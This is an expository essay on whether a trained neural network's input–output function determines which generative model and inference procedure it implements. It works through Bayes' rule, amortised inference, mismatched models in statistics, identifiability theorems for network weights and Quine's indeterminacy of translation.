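# Which model does a neural network perform inference for? The identifiability problem for trained networks

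## Generative models, inference procedures and trained networks

A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to a set of target answers. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a function from inputs to predictions. One can read these predictions as conclusions drawn from some description of the world. The identifiability problem for trained networks is that more than one description seems to fit.

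Suppose a network for medical diagnosis receives a list of symptoms and returns a probability for each disease. It might have stored an answer for each pattern of symptoms during training and simply look it up. Or it might hold a compact model of how diseases cause symptoms, and its layers might use that model to infer which diseases produced a fever and a rash. Either way, it could give every patient the same probabilities. The causal model would require less stored knowledge than the lookup but more elaborate inference, since a lookup involves almost none.

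*Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models* (Walecki, Buchard and colleagues, 2018) trains a network on imaginary patients drawn from a medical model of about 1,200 risk factors, diseases and symptoms that experts built by hand. *Learning from the experts* (Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues, 2018) similarly trains a network on cases simulated from a descendant of Internist-1, a diagnostic program of the early 1980s. The first paper describes its network as performing inference on the medical model. The second reviews earlier attempts at inference on a model of this kind, then treats diagnosis as classification instead. The two training methods differ in detail, but hardly enough to explain why one network should be doing inference and the other not.

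### Two things called a model

Some of the confusion comes from the word "model", which machine-learning researchers use for a trained network and statisticians use for a description of how data arise. Both uses appeared in the comments under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a 2018 post by Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was explaining a scheme in which an AI system would represent models and facts as "big trees of messages", and in which one would then "train a model" to act on compressed versions of those trees. Dai asked whether Christiano was using the word both for a data structure that represents some aspect of the world and for something like a neural net that takes that data structure as input or output. Anyone who merges the two senses assumes the disputed claim that the trained network is a description of the world.

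*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) brings together vision scientists from two rival camps, who needed a box of definitions to make their disagreement clear. The paper defines a "world model" as one that captures which scenes are likely, or how things in the world cause the image on the retina. An "inference model" is any function from an observation to an estimate of the hidden facts behind it, so a trained network can be an inference model without containing a world model.

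To avoid confusion, we use *model* only for the description of how data arise and call the trained function a *network*. An *inference procedure* is an algorithm that takes a model and an observation and returns an exact or approximate answer to a question about what the observation does not determine.

### Bayes' rule with one disease and one symptom

Most models in this debate are joint probability distributions. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values that the variables can take. Suppose that 1% of patients have a certain disease, that 90% of those with the disease cough, and that 10% of everyone else coughs too. These (invented) numbers fix the whole joint distribution:

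| | Cough | No cough | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| No disease | 0.099 | 0.891 | 0.99 |
| Total | 0.108 | 0.892 | 1 |

The disease is the *hidden cause*: the doctor sees the cough and wants to know about the disease. The 1% is the *prior*, the probability of the hidden cause before anyone looks at the patient. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observation under each hypothesis, here 0.9 with the disease and 0.1 without it. The *posterior* is the probability of the disease once the cough is taken into account, and Bayes' rule gives it:

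P(disease | cough) = P(cough | disease) × P(disease) / P(cough) = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.108 = 1/12

So a coughing patient has about an 8% chance of having the disease. The cough multiplied the odds by nine, from 1:99 to 1:11, but the disease was rare to begin with.

### Exact and approximate inference

The denominator, P(cough), is the hardest part of the formula to compute because it adds up the probability of coughing over every possible state of the hidden causes. One disease has two states. Ten diseases that can occur together have 1,024, and the 630 diseases in Ravuri's knowledge base have around 10^189, which is too many to add up one at a time.

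Exact algorithms avoid the full sum where the model's structure allows it. Medical models of this sort are usually Bayesian networks (no relation to neural networks), which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and in which each variable depends directly only on its parents. *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2024) describes the most widely used exact method, which groups the variables into overlapping clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree and passes partial sums along the branches. Two sweeps of the tree give the probability of each of the *n* variables, in a total time that grows as *n* × exp(*w*), where the width *w* reflects the size of the largest cluster. The running time therefore depends much more on the width than on the number of variables. A thousand variables in a long chain take little computation, but a few dozen diseases that could all explain the same symptoms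 can take far too much, because observing the symptoms makes the diseases dependent on one another and the algorithm has to handle them jointly.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem altogether. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) cites Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference on arbitrary Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a page from the French national research organisation CNRS, lists a 1993 proof by Dagum and Luby that approximate inference is also NP-hard. Both results concern the worst case, and inference on many useful networks is much easier.

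In practice people approximate the posterior. A sampling method might draw 1,000 patients from the prior, about ten of whom have the disease, and weight each patient by the probability of a cough given their condition. The ten sick patients contribute 10 × 0.9 = 9 and the 990 healthy ones contribute 990 × 0.1 = 99, so the estimated probability of disease is 9/108, which is again 1/12. The estimate converges on the right answer as the number of samples grows, but it can take an enormous number of them when the observation is improbable under the prior. Variational methods instead pick a simple family of distributions and search it for the member closest to the true posterior. They can be fast, but if the family doesn't contain the true posterior, they can't reach it however long they run.

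Walecki and colleagues used 300 million samples and ran eight graphics processors for five days to get trustworthy posteriors for just 200 test cases. They also point out that a more complex medical model can reduce the risk of a dangerous error, but inference then takes more computation.

That rule holds for models that run from causes to effects. If a model already lists the posteriors, inference is trivial however large the model is. The cough example can be written this way with three numbers: 10.8% of patients cough, 1/12 of those who cough have the disease, and about 0.1% of those who don't cough have it. Multiplying these out gives the same table as before, and diagnosing a patient doesn't require Bayes' rule. But such a list can be enormous. Ravuri's knowledge base has 4,600 possible findings, so a list with one row for every pattern of presence and absence would need more than 10^1384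 rows. The causal model is much simpler, but inference in it is complex.

### Generative and discriminative approaches

Statisticians have long distinguished between generative and discriminative approaches. A *generative* approach aims to represent the joint distribution of causes and observations, typically as a prior times a likelihood. A *discriminative* approach aims to represent only the posterior, the probability of the cause given the observation. Peters and colleagues explain that the posterior is already the goal of inference, so one can use the fitted discriminative function directly, whereas someone with a prior and a likelihood must still "invert" them to get an answer. But the generative model also lets one work out things that the discriminative one doesn't, such as how common coughing is or what symptoms to expect in a patient known to be ill.

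A neural network can compute exactly the same posterior as a Bayesian model. *Bayesian models and neural networks*, by Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, works through the classic case of naive Bayes with two classes, a generative model in which the symptoms are independent of one another given the class. The posterior log odds of the two classes are then a constant plus a contribution from each symptom. The smallest possible neural network, with no intermediate layers, adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−total)). This curve converts log odds into a probability, so with the right weights the network's output equals the Bayesian posterior for every input.

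For the cough, the weight is ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 4.39, and the bias is ln(0.01/0.99) + ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −6.79. A coughing patient gives a total of −2.40, which the logistic curve turns into a probability of 1/12. Fitting the network to patient records, without using Bayes' rule, could have produced the same weight and bias. The prior and the two likelihoods determine the weight and the bias, but those three probabilities cannot be recovered from only two numbers, so we cannot tell from the network which generative model it came from.

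A network's wiring also doesn't show whether its approach is generative or discriminative. Feed-forward networks, which send signals straight from input to output without loops, can approximate practically any function, including the one that carries out inference on a generative model. Some discriminative systems do have loops. Peters and colleagues therefore reject the view that feed-forward networks must be discriminative and that generative inference needs loops to guess, check and revise.

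### Amortised inference

Sampling and variational methods start from scratch with each new patient. *Amortised inference* does most of the computation in advance, by training a network to give in a single pass the answer that an inference procedure would otherwise compute separately for each case. Griffiths and colleagues call such a network a recognition network or inference network.

Walecki and colleagues, for example, train their network on patients simulated from the medical model. For each training example, they draw a complete patient record, with every disease and symptom filled in, and hide a random part of it. They feed the rest to the network and penalise it according to how much probability it gave to the wrong values for the full record. The training data contain no posteriors, but the network's outputs move towards them because posteriors give the lowest average penalty. If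 one in twelve of the simulated patients with a given set of visible findings has the disease, the output with the lowest average penalty for that set is 1/12. The training took 3 × 10^11 simulated patients and about six days on one graphics processor. After that, inference for a new patient takes one pass through the network.

The result is still an approximation, so the network's outputs also guide a sampling method that corrects them. On a synthetic graph of 798 variables, a million guided samples gave an average error of 0.004, against 0.012 for a million unguided ones. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in amortised inference generally. The training answers may be inaccurate if they come from an approximate method, and the network may reproduce them imperfectly. Because training minimises the average error over the cases it draws on, a network with little capacity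 reproduces the answers best for common cases. Their chapter reports an experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues in which a network with only two hidden units did clearly better on the kinds of problem that had dominated its training than on unfamiliar kinds.

The method has since spread beyond medicine. *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes its use in fields such as climate modelling, astrophysics and genomics, where analysts may face thousands or millions of related inference problems. Some of the networks it surveys return a single best estimate, others return an approximate posterior, and others speed up a conventional sampler. All of them need heavy computation for training but a negligible amount for each new dataset, and they become less accurate when the process that generates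 the data differs from the one used in training. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that the approximation is valid only for cases that the simulator can produce. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) tries to loosen that limit by continuing the training on real data, with a penalty for answers that contradict Bayes' rule.

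Distillation is a closely related method that trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which can be another network or system. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress a collection of networks into one that takes less computation to run. A student that reproduces the teacher's outputs does not necessarily keep the teacher's model of the world.

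### What is known about a network and what is in question

The developer of a network knows its architecture (the layout of units and connections) and every one of its weights. They usually have the training data too, and they can run the network on any input and record the output. Walecki's group also had the medical model that generated the data.

These facts leave open the *model–inference pair*, which is a model together with an inference procedure that gives the network's outputs when run on it. The pair would be *identifiable* if the available facts determined it uniquely, or up to differences that don't matter. For a network trained on hospital records, nobody wrote down a generative model, so there is no official candidate to check against. Even an official candidate might not help much. Peters and colleagues imagine a set of regression weights that maps observations to estimates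 of their causes. Most people would call these weights discriminative. They then imagine an identical set whose builder says the weights compute the posterior under a generative model. Peters and colleagues ask whether the builder's intention should change the label, and leave the question open.

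## Why one input–output function fits many model–inference pairs

Write f for the function that a trained network computes, M for a model and A for an inference procedure. The pair (M, A) *fits* the network if

A(M, x) = f(x) for every input x.

Here A(M, x) is the procedure's answer for the observation x. In the cough example, f maps "cough" to 1/12 and "no cough" to about 0.001. The table of four joint probabilities, combined with Bayes' rule, fits this function.

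By definition, a model–inference pair fits a network only if its output matches the network's exactly on every input, including inputs that never appeared in training. Hardly any model that a person would write down meets this condition for a real network, so in practice people accept a close match, which even more pairs satisfy. But the definition puts no condition on the steps that produce the output.

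### Two constructions that fit any network

A fancy model with trivial inference always exists. Take a network that returns a probability for each possible output y, and write f(y|x) for the probability of y on input x. Choose any distribution q over inputs that gives every input some probability, and define the joint distribution

p(x, y) = q(x) f(y|x).

None of these numbers is negative. For each x the values of f(y|x) add up to 1, so the total over all x and y equals the total of q, which is also 1. That makes p a proper joint distribution. The conditional probability of y given x is the joint probability divided by its sum over all outputs y′:

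p(y|x) = q(x) f(y|x) / Σ q(x) f(y′|x) = q(x) f(y|x) / q(x) = f(y|x).

The q cancels, so the conditional distribution of y given x equals the network's output for every x. (If q(x) were 0 for some input, the division would be 0/0.) A network that returns a single value is a special case, in which f(y|x) puts all its probability on that value.

Since q is free, this gives infinitely many models, and they can differ in ways that would matter to a doctor. In the original cough table, 10.8% of patients cough. If half of all patients cough instead and the network's two answers stay the same, the joint distribution changes a lot. The share of patients with the disease rises from 1% to 4.2%. The share who cough rises from 90% to about 99% among sick patients and from 10% to 48% among healthy ones. Bayes' rule still gives a coughing patient a 1/12 chance of having the disease.

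Any model can fit a network if the inference algorithm is unrestricted. Suppose a network for medical diagnosis computes the function f, and let M be a model of the tides. Let A be an algorithm that takes M and an input x, ignores M, and computes f(x). Then A(M, x) = f(x) for every x, so M and A together fit the network.

Most people will object that this A isn't inference, and that seems fair, but it is hard to say what would count. Requiring the procedure's answers to depend on the model isn't enough. Suppose A applies Bayes' rule correctly to every model except the tide model, for which it computes f. Its answers then depend on the model, but the tide model paired with A still produces f.

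A stricter rule would require A to be exact on every model. That rules out tide models, since exact inference on them doesn't return disease probabilities, but it leaves all the models built from q, because exact inference on each of them gives f. It also rules out the sampling and variational methods that people use in practice. One could instead allow A a limited error or favour the pair with the shortest description, but both options add a condition that the network's function doesn't supply.

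### Three steps of inference, or an exact answer

Both constructions are a bit silly, but a small example from signal processing shows that the ambiguity remains even when the model and the procedure are both sensible.

A hidden quantity z is usually close to zero but occasionally large. A sensor gives the reading x = dz + noise, where d is the sensor's gain and the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior on z is a Laplace distribution with density (λ/2) exp(−λ|z|), which has a sharp peak at zero. The average of |z| is 1/λ. In this example, d = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the average is 2.

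The task is to find the most probable z for a given reading. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, exp(−(x − dz)²/2) × exp(−λ|z|), and the z that maximises this product also minimises

½(x − dz)² + λ|z|.

For positive z the slope of this expression is −d(x − dz) + λ. Setting the slope to zero gives z = (x − λ/d)/d, which is positive only if x is greater than λ/d. Negative readings work the same way with the signs reversed. When x lies between −λ/d and λ/d, the minimum is at the kink, z = 0. One formula covers all of these cases:

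ẑ = (1/d) S(x, λ/d).

S(x, τ) is *soft-thresholding*, which moves x towards zero by τ and returns zero if x is within τ of zero. For example, S(2, 0.5) = 1.5, S(−2, 0.5) = −1.5 and S(0.3, 0.5) = 0. With d = 1 and λ = 0.5, the most probable value is therefore S(x, 0.5).

With many overlapping hidden causes there is usually no such formula, and a common method is *iterative soft-thresholding*. Each step moves z a little way down the slope of the squared error and then soft-thresholds the result. With step size η, the update is

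new z = S(z + ηd(x − dz), ηλ).

For d = 1, λ = 0.5 and η = ½, this becomes

new z = S((z + x)/2, 0.25).

Each step averages the current estimate with the reading, then moves the result towards zero by 0.25. If the estimate starts at z = 0 and the reading is x = 2, the first average is 1, and the first step gives 0.75. The average of 0.75 and 2 is 1.375, so the second step gives 1.125. The average of 1.125 and 2 is 1.5625, so the third step gives 1.3125. The exact answer is 1.5, and each step halves the remaining distance to it.

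The same pattern holds for every reading. Take x > 0.5, and suppose that after t steps the estimate is c(x − 0.5) for some number c between 0 and 1. At the start c = 0. The next step gives

(c(x − 0.5) + x)/2 − 0.25 = (c(x − 0.5) + (x − 0.5))/2 = ((1 + c)/2)(x − 0.5).

This is positive, so the threshold does nothing beyond subtracting 0.25. Each step therefore replaces c with (1 + c)/2, which halves the gap between c and 1. After k steps c = 1 − 2^−k. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first step thresholds x/2, whose size is at most 0.25, and returns zero, as does every later step. For x < −0.5 the calculation is the mirror image. So for every x, k steps return

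(1 − 2^−k) S(x, 0.5).

Now change the model and use exact inference. Write c for 1 − 2^−k, and set the gain to d = 1/c and the rate to λ = 0.5/c. The ratio λ/d is still 0.5, so the exact formula gives

(1/d) S(x, λ/d) = c S(x, 0.5),

which is the answer from the k steps, for every x.

| Steps with gain 1 and rate 0.5 | Answer at x = 2 | Gain at which this answer is exact | Rate at which this answer is exact |
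| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | 8/7 | 4/7 |
| no limit | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A tiny network can compute the three-step function. It needs two hidden units of the common ReLU type, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

f(x) = ⅞ max(0, x − 0.5) − ⅞ max(0, −x − 0.5).

One can read this network as doing approximate inference, stopped after three steps, for a sensor with gain 1, or as doing exact inference for a sensor with gain 8/7. Both models describe a sensor compactly, and each procedure actually uses its model. Engineers also train networks whose layers follow similar steps to infer many hidden causes at once, but in those networks, changing the gain and rate won't generally make up for stopping early.

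The two models predict exactly the same distribution of readings, because multiplying every z in the first model by 7/8 gives the second. If z is a convenient fiction with no scale of its own, the models differ only in their units and the difference is harmless. But if z is a displacement in millimetres that someone could check with a ruler, the models' values for the sensor's gain differ by 14%. At x = 2, the network's output is too low under one model and correct under the other.

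Changing the noise variance can give a model that differs from the original by more than a change of units. If the noise has variance v, the most probable value is (1/d) S(x, λv/d), so doubling v and halving λ doesn't change it. The three-step function is therefore also exact inference for a sensor with gain 8/7, rate 2/7 and noise variance 2. This model predicts readings with a variance of 34, whereas the original predicts 9. A batch of readings would soon show which model describes the sensor better, but not which one the network is using, because the network could be using a wrong model.

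### When people fit the model to the procedure

Here the trade between model and inference follows from algebra. Statisticians sometimes make a similar trade on purpose, because they know in advance that they can only use an inference procedure that takes little compute.

*Estimating the "Wrong" Graphical Model* (Wainwright, 2006) studies Markov random fields, which are graphs without arrows. Each edge has a strength that makes neighbouring variables more or less likely to take particular values together. A typical use is cleaning up a noisy image. One estimates the strengths from clean samples, then uses the fitted model to guess the clean version of a new noisy sample. Making this guess requires the *marginals*, which are the probabilities of each value at each node. Exact marginals generally take too long to compute on large graphs with loops, so Wainwright uses an approximate algorithm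 called tree-reweighted message passing, in which neighbouring nodes exchange numbers along the edges until the numbers stop changing.

Wainwright picks the parameters for which the approximate algorithm, run without any new observation, returns the marginals found in the data. He does this instead of estimating the true model as accurately as possible and then running the algorithm on it. His parameters are generally wrong, even with unlimited data, but their error and the algorithm's error partly cancel.

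The errors from a wrong model and an approximate algorithm can cancel completely when the new observation is pure noise. In Wainwright's set-up the observation is Y = αZ + √(1 − α²)W, where Z is the clean signal, W is noise and α runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a perfect copy). At α = 0 the observation carries no information about Z, so the best guess depends only on the marginals, and the wrong model with the approximate algorithm gives the right marginals. Wainwright calls the combination "functionally indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal behavior" in this limit. The true model with the same approximate algorithm usually gives the wrong marginals, and so the wrong guess. When α is close to 1, the observation is nearly clean and the accuracy of the marginals hardly matters.

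He tested this on a grid of 64 nodes whose neighbours tended to agree. For α up to about 0.40, the approximate algorithm made better predictions with the wrong model than with the true one. Above 0.40, the true model did slightly better. The approximate algorithm with the wrong model matches exact inference on the true model perfectly only for pure noise and approximately elsewhere, so this pair doesn't fit in the strict sense.

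The formula for the estimated parameters shows how the algorithm gets into the model. For two neighbouring nodes s and t, the estimate is

θ(s, t) = ρ(s, t) × log[P(s, t) / (P(s) P(t))].

The logarithm is computed from the data and compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the nodes were independent. But ρ(s, t), the probability that the edge appears in a randomly chosen tree connecting all the nodes, is a setting of the message-passing algorithm. Changing this setting gives different edge strengths for the same data, yet the algorithm still returns the same marginals when there is no new observation. The edge strengths therefore depend partly on the algorithm's setting and don't describe the image alone.

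A matched model doesn't make every algorithm accurate, though. Ordinary belief propagation, an older message-passing method, corresponds to setting every ρ to 1. Wainwright fitted a model to match it in the same way, and on weakly connected graphs it was slightly more accurate than the reweighted version. With strong connections, its error rose to as much as 50% above the optimum, and in some conditions it did worse than ignoring the edges. These problems began when the algorithm had more than one set of values at which it could settle. The data's marginals are one such set, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to reach them.

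*What Cannot be Learned with Bethe Approximations* (2012) proves a related limit for the Bethe approximation, which underlies ordinary belief propagation. For some data, the parameters learned with this approximation can't reproduce the data's marginals when the same approximation is used for inference. So if the procedure and the family of models are both fixed beforehand, some answers may be impossible to produce. This narrows the range of fitting pairs for someone who already knows the procedure, but the network's function doesn't reveal the procedure.

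#### Short runs of a sampler

Research on image generation has taken the trade further. An *energy-based model* assigns every possible image a number, its energy, and images with lower energy are more probable. One can draw a sample by starting from random noise and taking many small steps towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step. With enough steps, the samples follow the model's probabilities, but for images this can take impractically long.

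*Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) trains an energy-based model using short MCMC runs that start from noise and stop well before they converge. The paper then discards the learned energy as a model of the data and treats the short-run sampler as an image generator. In one demonstration, 200 steps turn random noise into a reconstruction of a face 64 pixels across.

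*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) compares training with converged and short sampling runs on two-dimensional toy data, where one can plot the true and learned distributions side by side. Training with converged runs gave an energy close to the true density. Training with short runs gave an energy that was not a valid description of the data, although the short-run samples still resembled the true distribution. So an accurate model sampled to convergence and an inaccurate model sampled briefly can produce similar points. Sampling the inaccurate model to convergence would give the wrong distribution.

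These are samplers, which don't answer a question about an observation, and the samples they generate match the data only roughly. Still, they give reason to doubt that a system with good outputs must contain a good model.

#### Models that are easy to approximate

In the examples so far, someone chose to match the model to the procedure. It can also happen by accident. Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, describe variational methods as a middle ground between sampling and settling for a single most probable value. When researchers use them to learn a model as well as to run it, they usually maximise

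log p(x | θ) − (gap between the approximate posterior and the true posterior under θ).

Changing the parameters θ can raise this score either by explaining the data better or by making the posterior easier to approximate. *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011) examines the difficulties of variational learning with time series, but the effect on the parameters can be seen even in a model without time.

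Suppose two independent hidden causes contribute to one reading, x = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + noise, where z₁, z₂ and the noise are all Gaussian with variance 1. The variance of x is w₁² + w₂² + 1. Any two pairs of weights with the same sum of squares predict the same distribution of readings, so the data can't distinguish w = (1, 1) from w = (√2, 0), which both give a variance of 3.

If the approximation treats the two causes as independent once x is known, it is wrong for w = (1, 1), because if z₁ explains a high reading, z₂ doesn't have to. The gap for the best approximation of this kind is ½ ln(4/3), or about 0.14 per observation. With w = (√2, 0), z₂ has no effect on x, so the approximation is exact and the gap is zero. Variational learning therefore ends up with a single cause, even if the world contains two equally strong ones. This result comes entirely from the choice of approximation, since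 neither the model nor the data favors a single cause.

Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a similar exchange between a network's weights and its unmeasured inputs. In one of their examples, a patient's response to a treatment depends on measured factors x, such as blood pressure, and unmeasured ones z, such as stress. In their simplest network, the output depends only on W(x + z), where W is a weight. Replacing W with W/C and z with (C − 1)x + Cz leaves the output unchanged. For example, if W = 2, x = 1 and z = 0.5, then W(x + z) is 3. With C = ½, the weight becomes 4 and the unmeasured factor becomes −0.25, which also gives 3.

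With this change, the weights and the inferred stress levels can shift together without affecting the fit to any patient in the training data. The new "stress" depends on blood pressure, which violates the model's assumption that the two are independent. Yacoby and colleagues prove that Bayesian inference often favors the altered version anyway. If the measured inputs are large enough compared with the hidden ones, then for some values of C below 1, the probability that the altered version has a higher joint posterior than the truth approaches 1 as the data grow. The altered version also predicts badly for new patients, whose stress levels have to come from the prior, so testing on new patients would expose this mistake. Testing on new patients can't distinguish two model–inference pairs that fit f on every input, because those pairs make the same predictions for new patients too.

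### Recovering the weights from the function

Some theorems recover a network's internals from its function. They don't contradict the argument above, because they concern whether two networks with the same function must have the same weights, not which model the networks perform inference for.

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the function. Many networks use the S-shaped function tanh, for which tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). In these networks, flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. In some networks, the weights can vary much more freely. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give the example γ + δσ(α + βx), where σ is the logistic curve. If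 δ = 0 and γ = ½, the output is ½ for every x, whatever α and β are.

The theorems give conditions under which swaps and sign flips are the only changes that preserve the function. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, describe one such result, which Charles Fefferman proved for tanh networks. He required every weight and bias to be non-zero, the biases within a layer to differ in absolute value, and certain ratios of weights not to be simple fractions. The function then determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and every weight and bias, up to swaps and sign flips. Weights chosen at random satisfy these conditions with probability 1. But Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that practitioners would hardly call such networks typical, because every neuron has to connect to every neuron in the next layer.

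Some condition is unavoidable. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights and biases, one can shift outgoing weight from one to the other without any effect on the output. The choice of nonlinearity matters too. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, settle the question in full generality for a class of functions that includes tanh, and also show how badly uniqueness can fail elsewhere. Their example is the clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), which satisfies

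ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1).

One neuron can therefore become two, and one of those two can split again, indefinitely. This produces infinitely many different networks that compute the same function. Their theorems also assume one knows the function on its entire domain. A finite set of examples is consistent with at least as many networks, and usually more.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove something closer to what a person studying a language model might want. Their theorem covers networks that turn an input x into a list of M numbers, F(x), and each candidate output y into another such list, G(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(F(x)·G(y)), where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. Language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. If two such networks give the same probabilities,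 then the log of the ratio between any two outputs, a and b, must also agree:

(G₁(a) − G₁(b))·F₁(x) = (G₂(a) − G₂(b))·F₂(x).

With enough different outputs (at least M + 1 classes for a classifier), this gives M independent equations for each x, with coefficients that don't depend on x. Solving them gives F₁(x) = B F₂(x), with the same invertible matrix B for every x. The two networks therefore have the same internal representation, up to a linear change of coordinates.

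This is a strong result about what two networks share, but it holds because the output probabilities almost completely determine F, the last stage before the output. The proof is the same whether those probabilities came from approximate inference in one model or exact inference in another.

The sensor network has input weights of 1 and −1, biases of −0.5, and output weights of ⅞ and −⅞. Swapping its two units leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling one unit's input weight and bias and halving its output weight. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite work showing that, for some ReLU architectures, swaps and rescalings of this kind are the only changes that preserve the function. Even if such a theorem applied here and someone recovered the weights perfectly, they couldn't tell whether ⅞ was 1 − 2^−3, from stopping after three steps, or 1 divided by a gain of 8/7.

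The same holds for any network, because whether a pair fits depends only on f. Two networks with different weights and the same f have the same fitting pairs, so knowing the weights, as the developer does, can't eliminate any of them. The weights would help only if we also required the intermediate steps of A to correspond to something inside the network.

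## The view that nothing settles which model the network uses

If many model–inference pairs fit a network, one might conclude that the question of which pair it uses has no answer. People who say this can mean quite different things, and they often switch between meanings during an argument.

The *ignorance claim* is that one pair is right but we can't tell which from our evidence. The *no-fact claim* is that no pair is right. The *purpose claim* is that a pair can be right or wrong only relative to what someone wants it for.

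In the smallest network for the cough example, the weight and bias fit many different priors and likelihoods. Suppose a programmer calculated the weight and bias from one set of these probabilities, then lost her notes. According to the ignorance claim, the network uses one of these sets, but we can't recover which. According to the no-fact claim, the programmer used a particular set, but the network just has a weight and a bias. According to the purpose claim, the answer depends on what the model is needed for. A doctor who expects the disease to become twice as common needs a causal model so that she can raise the prior and leave the likelihoods alone. An engineer who only wants to run the diagnosis on a cheap chip can treat the network as a table with two rows.

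The ignorance claim and the no-fact claim contradict each other, because only the ignorance claim allows a right answer about which model the network uses. Yet people often offer evidence for the ignorance claim as if it supported the no-fact claim. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, but he either did or he didn't. Concluding that there is no fact because we can't discover one requires a further principle, such as that a difference no possible evidence could reveal is not a real difference, and many philosophers reject that principle.

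Williams and Drayson draw a related distinction in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*. Some researchers use Bayesian theory to describe how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, without reference to the causes in between, while others make claims about the mechanism. A researcher who has only described how outputs depend on inputs has not yet made any claim about the system's internals, including the claim that facts about them don't exist or can't be known.

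### An argument that there is nothing to tell

The no-fact claim is the most surprising of the three. The best argument for it depends on defining *the computation* broadly, to include the network's function, all its intermediate values, and how those values would change if someone altered an input or a weight.

1. More than one model–inference pair matches everything about the network's computation.
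2. No fact beyond the computation favours one of these pairs over the others.
3. If no fact favours one of the matching pairs, then no fact makes it the pair that the network uses.
4. So there is no fact about which of the matching pairs the network uses.

Premise 1 goes further than the earlier result about fitting pairs, which concerned only the function. We can extend the sensor example to support this premise by building a deeper network whose three stages carry out the three steps of iterative soft-thresholding in order. The network is built for the original sensor, with gain 1, rate 0.5 and noise variance 1, and uses a step size of ½.

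If the noise has variance v, each step becomes

new z = S(z + ηd(x − dz)/v, ηλ).

Now set the gain to 1, the variance to 2, the rate to 0.25 and the step size to 1:

new z = S(z + (x − z)/2, 0.25) = S((z + x)/2, 0.25).

This is the same step as before, so the same three stages run the same algorithm on two different models. The hidden quantity has an average size of 2 in one model and 4 in the other. Nobody could tell the models apart by watching the stages or interfering with them, because every intermediate number is the same. Someone could tell them apart if the network stored the noise variance as a separate number, but it stores only the ½ and the 0.25.

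Premise 3 is hard to deny unless one believes in facts that nothing else accounts for. That leaves premise 2 to carry the weight.

Suppose two laboratories have different sensors, one for each of these models. Each builds a three-stage network from its own model, and the two networks turn out identical. Anyone who says that the first laboratory's network uses the first laboratory's model thinks that history matters. History is a fact beyond the computation, so they must reject premise 2. A defender of the premise can point out that if someone swapped the two networks, both laboratories would carry on exactly as before.

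The swap isn't decisive, because history sometimes matters in cases like this. The English word "gift" and the German word "Gift" have the same letters, but the German one means poison. That meaning depends on how German speakers have used the word, and can't be found by inspecting the letters. Similarly, a laboratory's history might well settle which quantity its network's output is about. It seems less clear that this history settles which noise variance the network assumes. For most trained networks, the only relevant history is the training, which doesn't rule out that the network uses a wrong model.

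### Quine on translation

The philosopher W. V. Quine defended a similar conclusion about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who has no dictionary and hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the natural translation, but "undetached rabbit part" also fits, since the parts are there whenever the rabbit is. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but she first has to translate the local expression for "is the same as". If she takes it to mean "belongs to the same animal as", the rabbit-part translation still fits. An odd translation of one expression compensates for an odd translation of another, much as a larger step size compensates for noisier readings.

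Quine held that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still disagree about individual sentences, and that no fact would make either manual correct. He distinguished this from an ordinary shortage of evidence. Rival theories of physics might also fit all possible observations, but he thought that even all the physical facts would not determine which translation is correct.

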